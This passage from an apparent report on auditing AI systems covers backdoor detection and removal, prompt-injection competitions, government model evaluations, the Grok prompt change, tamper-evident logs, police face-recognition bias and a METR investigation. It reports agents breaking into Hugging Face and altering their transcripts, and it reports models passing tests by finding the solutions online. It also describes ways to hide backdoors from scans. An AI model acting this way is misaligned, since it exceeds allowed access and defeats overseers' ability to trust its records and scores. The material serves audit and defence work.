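Here h is the list of activations in one layer for prompt x, and the sum runs over all the layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists. A prompt with an unusually high score may be close to a trigger.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger without having entered it.

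Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight models with backdoors, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it picked up a signal in all of them. They also tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had trained and found little sign that the model had memorised the poisoned training data. Only one of the 512 texts it generated freely was related to the backdoor.

The method only ranks the groups of prompts, so a person has to decide whether the top ones are evidence of a backdoor. About 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, even if the model is clean. The researchers also included a few groups that they knew to be close to the triggers, which made the task easier than a real audit would be. Finally, the method depends on triggers that have a meaning, because a random string of characters has no related subjects for the auditor to find.

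Haselhorst and colleagues then tried, as an attacker might, to train the Harry Potter backdoor so that it wouldn't show, and they conclude that hiding a backdoor this way weakens it. Their strongest attempt moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. A milder attempt is more troubling because it moved the group to 31st, where an auditor reading the top ten would miss it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. It also went off in 8% of cases when it shouldn't have, so somebody might notice it in use. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

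An auditor who has the original version of a model can compare the two versions more directly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) ran the same prompts through a small model before and after someone had added a backdoor, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Kumar then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to look for a feature that appeared only with the trigger. Every prompt that the best feature flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger.

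That figure is low because of how Kumar set up the test. A feature counted as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, which is 125. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them. A more serious problem for auditors is that Kumar picked the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which someone who didn't know the trigger could not have done.

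Attackers can adapt to these methods too, by training a model so that its activations look similar with and without the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that does not depend on activation patterns, and reports perfect detection on a model that researchers had disguised in this way. However, the method works by separating inputs with a trigger from clean ones, so it helps only if the model receives an input with the trigger.

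Even an auditor who knows what a backdoor does may not be able to find the trigger that sets it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case, concentrating on triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why removal remains uncertain

The obvious response to a backdoor is to throw the model away. Reese and colleagues found that this was often impractical, because a large model is expensive to replace, so TrojAI added rounds in which teams tried to repair models. NIST scored each repair on how much of the backdoor it eliminated and how much of the model's ability it preserved:

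fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × B₁/B₀

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's attack success rates before and after the repair, and B₀ and B₁ are the model's scores on a general test. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 30% and lowers the test score from 60 to 54, its fidelity is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect repair.

The best score for removing backdoors from language models was about 0.52, roughly equivalent to halving the attack success rate without reducing the model's ability. Removal has worked better in smaller text classifiers. In one of the Purdue team's experiments, it reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%, so about one attack in 17 still succeeded.

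The part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger may not be the part that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. The researchers found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Deleting the features that respond most clearly to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

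Further training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Anthropic's researchers found that their sleeper agents kept their backdoors through standard safety training. When the researchers trained models on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers, by exploiting internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. If such a method proved reliable, an organisation could apply it as a precaution to every model it downloaded. But repairs tend to reduce a model's ability, and most of the models would have had no backdoor to remove.

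Checking a repair is as hard as finding the backdoor. An auditor can confirm that the known trigger no longer works, but variants of it might still work, and the attacker may have planted a second backdoor. If the trigger fails in 1,000 attempts after a repair, the auditor should report only that result, not that the model is free of backdoors.

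## How is a running system checked for attacks and unauthorised changes?

A model with no backdoor can still go wrong after an organisation puts it into service. Outsiders can send it hostile inputs, an employee can change its instructions, and a supplier can deliver an update that someone has tampered with. An auditor needs different evidence for each threat:

| Threat | What the attacker changes | What an auditor can collect |
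|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | Only the material the system reads | Stored inputs and outputs, logs of the system's actions, results of new attack tests |
| Insider changes | Instructions, settings, filters or the model | Change records, access logs, a comparison of the approved version with the running one |
| Compromised components | A model, dataset or piece of software before it arrives | An inventory of components, file fingerprints, suppliers' security notices, backdoor scans |

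An auditor who collects only one kind of evidence can easily miss an attack. For example, change records look normal after a prompt injection because the attacker did not change the system's files.

### Altered images and hijacked agents

An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels it. To measure resistance to this attack, testers limit how much each pixel may change, then search within that limit for a version of each image that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and the testers find a successful alteration for 190 of those 950. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%. The classifier still labels 760 of the 1,000 correctly, so its "robust accuracy" is 76%. The true figure may be lower, but not higher, because a more thorough search could find successful alterations for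 more images.

With language models, the main worry is prompt injection against agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this "agent hijacking". A test scenario has an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker could insert text, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. In early tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from researchers at ETH Zurich that includes an office workspace and a bank. Because the bank is simulated, no real money is lost if a hijacked agent sends funds to an attacker.

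### 272,000 attacks on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

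Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The most and least resistant models did as follows in the 37 scenarios of the main rounds:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

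Persistent attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios, so an organisation that saw only the 0.5% success rate per attempt might wrongly think the model was almost immune. The successes also seem to have been concentrated in certain scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance and participants had divided their attempts equally, each scenario would have faced about 324 attempts, and attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. Either the model was much weaker in some situations than in others, or participants kept returning to the scenarios where they had already found a weakness. The average is a poor guide to the risk for a company whose use resembles one of the 13 scenarios.

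The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those did not count as successful attacks because its answer failed other criteria, such as concealment. For a bank that wants to know how often an agent would send money to a thief, the 16% figure is more useful.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, although they may adapt over several turns. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude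 Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

### Why one low figure can mislead

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this mode resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and the attack success rate was 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

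Both results can be correct. When an attack fails in all of n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent, and if each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test, and the firm had not tried Rehberger's.

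Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on all the others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while those that had beaten a Qwen model never worked on Opus. An auditor who tested a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one could therefore give the strong model a nearly perfect score. Published attacks also become less useful as developers learn to block them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that, for this reason, security tests have to keep changing.

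An average can also hide a serious weakness. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that wrote compliance documents from source material containing hidden instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 55.8% of the time on average. Those that told it to override its instructions worked 30% of the time, but those meant to falsify the document worked every time. A company that relies on such documents would care much more about the success rate of the falsification attacks than about the average.

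A success rate for single attempts doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds. In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. VentureBeat reports a test by the security company Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. VentureBeat also compared what developers publish and found only one that gave success rates for up to 200 attempts.

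### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering both security and political content. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

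In the hijacking test, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the leading US models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on users' login details. A 12-fold difference could mean rates of 12% and 1% or of 60% and 5%, which would pose very different risks to a buyer.

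With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The political test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. CAISI found that DeepSeek's answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models' answers did.

CAISI also found that the best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so weaknesses in those models could affect many other companies' products.

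### Later evaluations

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, but the later evaluations have been narrower:

| Model and date of report | What CAISI tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Ability, political content | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the best US models; cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
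| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | No public hijacking attack worked |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber ability and safeguards, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks |

The language of a political test matters because Kimi K2's results differed between Chinese and English, and an auditor who had asked only in English would have found little. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

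CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detailed of these hijacking tests. CAISI tested four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions for each in emails, calendar events or documents. It started with 31 publicly available attacks and used one set of scenarios to pick the most effective attack for each model and each combination of task and hiding place. It then measured that attack's success on a second set. This imitates an attacker who practises first, and using separate scenarios keeps the selection from inflating the measured success rate.

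None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but fewer than the US models whose weights are private. The tailored test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so it is much weaker evidence about other situations.

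### The objection to a government testing a rival's models

When the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, released the DeepSeek results, Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties evaluating adversaries' systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. An accounting firm with a comparable interest in its client's competitor would not count as independent.

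This is a good reason to examine the choice of tests, which can favour one side even if every measurement is accurate. The political test measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but had no equivalent measure for the US government's preferred narratives. Its results support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat party positions, but showing that US models are politically neutral would require broader tests, like those for political slant described earlier.

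The conditions of a test can also favour one side. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra filters, but tested the US models through their developers' services with the public safeguards switched on. CAISI said it did this because a customer who hosted the Chinese models would get them in that form. The comparison is useful to such a customer, but it doesn't show which developer trained the more resistant model. CAISI acknowledges that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

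The security findings have some outside support. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through the company's official service, and three kinds of attack got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. That test covered a newer model and jailbreaking, so it supports the hijacking result only indirectly. In the public competition, attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, but CAISI helped analyse the data, so this evidence is not fully independent.

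CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies, including GLM-5.2's resistance to public attacks and DeepSeek V4 Pro's low cost. It committed to its benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation in advance, so it could not pick the least flattering ones afterwards. On balance, the security results should be taken seriously, but Lutnick's broader conclusion about foreign AI goes well beyond them. If an institute in a country allied with neither side repeated the hijacking and political tests, its results would be more convincing than further assurances from either government.

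### The change to Grok's instructions

An employee may be able to change a system's behaviour without attacking the model. A company can edit a chatbot's standing instructions, known as its system prompt, in minutes. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this lasted several hours and that users noticed it because the false claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions. If the new instruction had affected only answers about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

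xAI's statement, reproduced by Neowin, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes. xAI did not name anyone, but its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that an insider was responsible.

In response, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to its review process, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, so its controls had apparently failed twice in three months.

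Techyes reports that the prompts xAI then published included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". Neowin described xAI as the first leading AI company to publish such prompts, but Techyes notes that Anthropic also publishes its own. If the published prompts are the ones in use, outsiders can compare each version with the next and object to changes.

An auditor would want details that the public did not get, including the exact text of the change, the user account that made it, how the person responsible got round the review, and a list of any other changes that had skipped review since February. Without these, readers had only xAI's description of what had happened.

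### Fingerprints and signed change records

Software could have detected a change like this within a minute by comparing file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for any file, whether it holds a page of instructions or billions of model weights. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code. If a program checks every minute that the running instructions have the same fingerprint as the last approved version, an edit at 3:15 should set off an alarm by 3:16, even if nobody has noticed a strange answer.

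The comparison is only as reliable as the record of what the company approved. In a signed change record, the person who proposes a change and the person who reviews it each add a digital signature, made with a secret key that only they should hold. Anyone with the matching public keys can confirm that both people signed that exact text. An auditor can then search the running system's history for any version that lacks a valid pair of signatures. The auditor should also check who holds the secret keys, because someone with both could approve their own changes.

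These records reveal unauthorised changes, but they do not show whether an authorised change was wise. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later reversed some changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist answers. A harmful instruction with two valid signatures would pass every fingerprint check, so auditors still need to test the system's behaviour after each important change.

### What logs can reveal

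Logs are the main evidence of a past prompt injection. A useful log records what the user asked, which documents the system read, which versions of the model and instructions were running, and every action the system took. Successful attacks in the competition usually left no sign in the final answer. For example, a user who asked for a summary of the day's emails would see an ordinary summary, but the log would show that the agent had also marked an important message as read, and which email it had opened just before.

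CAISI examined the records of its own tests and discovered that some models had passed cybersecurity tasks by finding the solutions online. In one set of 40 tasks, it identified three such cases involving GPT-5 and one involving OpenAI's o3. Anyone looking only at the scores would have taken these passes as evidence of skill.

Someone still has to read the logs, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Auditors can narrow the search by first finding rare and consequential actions, such as payments to new accounts, and then reading the text that came before them. This method will miss attacks that affect only what the system tells the user.

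An insider may also try to delete the evidence. One defence is to include in each log entry the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and hiding the change would mean rewriting every later entry. The organisation can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party each day, so that even a complete rewrite would not match the outside party's copy. The method protects only what the system recorded, so if someone switches off logging for an hour, the log will have a gap.

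### Component inventories

An organisation can't check a supplier's component if it doesn't know it has it. A component inventory lists each part of a system with its version, source, installation date and, where possible, fingerprint. The inventory for the hospital assistant described earlier would cover everything from the model to the software that displays its answers. Suppose a supplier announces that attackers inserted malicious code into version 4.2 of a program that reads patient records. With a complete inventory, the hospital can find out in minutes whether it ever installed that version. An auditor can test the inventory by choosing some files on the live system and checking that each is listed.

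Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, a public hosting site. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's evaluation agents breached Hugging Face's infrastructure in summer 2026, the break-in that METR investigated. After an incident like that, a customer can compare the fingerprint of its copy of a model with the one the developer published. The published fingerprint should come from somewhere other than the hosting site, because an intruder who could replace the model file there could also replace the fingerprint. A developer's digital signature is safer, because an intruder would need the developer's secret key to forge it.

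A matching fingerprint confirms that the customer has the file the developer released. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the release, the fingerprint will still match, so the auditor would also need the scans described in the previous section. Customers who rent a model through a supplier's service never receive the file, so they can record the version name the supplier gives them but can't calculate a fingerprint to confirm it.

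## Why are systems in daily use hard to audit?

People depend on live systems, so auditors can't test them as freely as they could test a model in a laboratory. Running thousands of test cases could slow down a hospital's triage assistant while patients wait, and testing whether a bank's live agent can be hijacked could move real money. The records that auditors need are also full of personal data, and the organization being audited can change the system as soon as the audit ends.

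British police ran into most of these difficulties with the software they use to identify suspects from photographs.

### A test on actors and cadets

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When police have a picture of an unknown person, usually from CCTV or a phone, they can search for similar faces among these photographs. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

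An auditor could not safely run thousands of trial searches on a real police photo database. Each search might return photographs of people with no connection to any crime, and an officer might act on them. A bias test also requires knowing each person's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, describes a way round both problems. The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets who agreed to take part and stated their own ethnicity. The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs to search, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The database also contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in 3,914 others, where any match was therefore wrong.

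This design protected the public and let the laboratory know the right answer to every search, but it made the test easier than real police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks like the person in the picture. At the same settings, the live system would probably produce more false matches than the test did.

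### False matches by group

The software scores how alike two faces are and lists a custody photograph only if its score exceeds a threshold. The laboratory counted a false positive whenever a search for someone who was not in the database returned at least one person:

| Person in the search picture | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
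| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a wrong person about 99 times, compared with about once for white women. The rate of wrong matches also varied by age, from 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 to 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. The person at risk is the stranger in the database, who could become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The two usually belong to the same group.

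Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That is correct, but the multiple is imprecise and varies with the setting. For white volunteers as a whole, the rate at 0.80 was 0.04%, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it, was also 0.04%, as one would expect if a single volunteer had produced all the false matches. At 0.70, Black women's rate was only about five times white women's, although the gap had grown from 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 57. There is little doubt about the bias, because the differences between white volunteers and the other two ethnic groups were statistically significant at 0.80.

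Whom police forces search for also affects who appears among the false matches. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, their share would fall to 9%. White men would then make up 29%, despite accounting for about 69% of the arrests the laboratory counted, and Asian men would make up 27%, with about 7% of the arrests. An auditor who tested only the software, without asking how forces use it, could not predict who comes under suspicion.

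### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

A higher threshold removes false matches but loses some true ones. In the test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false matches but reduced the share of searches that found the right person from 99.0% to 91.9%. At 0.90, the software found 99% of the Asian men in the database but only 83% of the Black men. A high threshold therefore creates a disparity of its own, though a missed match does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

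Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later the council reversed the order because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, and according to the council's documents, "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and expressed confidence that reissued training and guidance would guard against the bias.

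The drop was far steeper than expected from the laboratory's figures. Image quality is probably one reason, since a blurred CCTV picture tends to score lower than a good photograph even when it shows the right person. But the police figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. Out of every 1,000 searches, 560 returned somebody before the threshold was raised and only 140 did afterwards. The 420 that no longer returned anyone must have included some that had pointed to criminals and some that had pointed only to strangers. Without knowing how many there were of each, we cannot tell how much the higher threshold reduced the number of crimes solved or the number of people wrongly suspected.

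Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police had a real operational problem, but "fewer leads" was a poor measure of it, because a system that returned a random stranger for every search would produce more leads than either setting did.

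The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office summary puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, this was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. The summary also describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which at those thresholds include ordinary searches for Black women who have never been in custody.

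People outside government and policing found out much later. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The laboratory had tested the system carefully, but the organisation that commissioned the test controlled when anyone else saw the results.

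### Errors that nobody records

By November 2025, no police force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database. That is weak reassurance, because someone police question and release may never learn that a face search was the reason. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a man named Choudhury who found out only after complaining to Thames Valley Police. The force acknowledged that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

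His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported on these searches in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a seller of face comparison software, gives some of the inspectors' figures. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. An auditor would want to know how many of those pointed to the right person. But the inspectors found that police did not always log their use of the system, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

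Fraud records have the same gap as hiring and loan records, because a benefits agency doesn't learn whether the claims it never investigates are fraudulent. To estimate how much fraud its system misses, and whether it misses more in some groups, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims as well as the ones the system flags. These extra investigations take up staff time and subject people to scrutiny without any particular reason to suspect them.

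The police could fill part of the gap in their data more cheaply by recording what happened after each match, but they would often still not know whether an unidentified person was in the database. The laboratory solved that problem by using volunteers, but their photographs were unrealistically good. Auditors of live systems often face the same choice between known answers and realistic conditions, and combining both kinds of evidence is usually better than relying on either alone.

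### How staff change a system's effect

The police defence of the lower threshold depends on human review. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The National Physical Laboratory explicitly excluded this review from its test, so its figures can't be used to evaluate the claim that officers catch the software's mistakes.

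The inspectors found the review unreliable in some cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did too little checking before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Staff also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

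Thames Valley Police concluded that Choudhury's arrest was not racial profiling, since officers had assessed the images themselves. That argument is less convincing because the software had already selected his photograph for its resemblance to the suspect. An officer who agreed that the faces looked alike was partly confirming the reason Choudhury was on the software's list.

Staff can distort a system's effect by departing from its scores as well as by trusting them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) describes both tendencies in American anti-fraud work, where examiners may rely too much on a risk score or favour familiar kinds of fraud. He regards both as predictable when people decide under pressure, and argues that pilots and audits should examine how people use a tool as well as whether the model is accurate. The article's published summary gives no figures on how common either tendency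 is, so it supports investigating the problem more than any estimate of its size.

A made-up example shows how an audit of the model could miss the second tendency. A fraud detector gives the same high score to 100 claims from group A and 100 from group B, and 10 in each group are fraudulent. Investigators look at 80 of the claims from group A, because these resemble cases they have seen before, and 40 from group B. People in group A are twice as likely to be investigated, even though their scores are the same. The investigators will find about eight frauds in group A and four in group B. If the agency trains its next model on those findings, the model may learn to treat group A as more dishonest.

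Staff discretion can also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault sometimes caused staff to see miscalculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. An auditor therefore cannot assume that human review makes a system safer or that it makes no difference. To measure its effect, the auditor needs records of the score, what the staff member saw, the decision and, where possible, the outcome.

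Oversight of the British searches is increasing. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the data protection regulator audited five police forces that use face recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. In November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

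### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors of a live system usually depend on the organisation they are auditing for evidence, especially after an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

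The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI asked to add. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's plans to fix the problem. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, which a customer or regulator would probably have wanted to know.

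The investigators could not query the main model involved in the incident, so they could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards. This may well have been a sensible security measure, but it meant the investigators had to rely on records of past behaviour.

OpenAI selected those records too. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that did something relevant but unexpected. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice beyond the planned two-day visit and gave them a broader set of records. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

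To test how complete the evidence was, they then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that had written it. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors who receive a selection of records can run a similar check if they have a second source to compare it with. A hiring auditor, for example, could pick real applicants from an employer's email system and check whether they appear in the decision data.

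Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. They tried to check its work by hand but acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them without their noticing.

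OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

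Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have, and note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. Their short summary makes the arrangement sound more restrictive than it was, since OpenAI repeatedly supplied extra data when asked and let the investigators question nine of its researchers. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, and if it had ended the visit after the planned two days, the investigators would have had a much smaller and less representative set of records and no way to get more.

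### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audit applies to a particular version with particular settings, such as the match threshold in the police searches. Organisations may keep an old version for years. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when the supplier had reached 5.9. The supplier said that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

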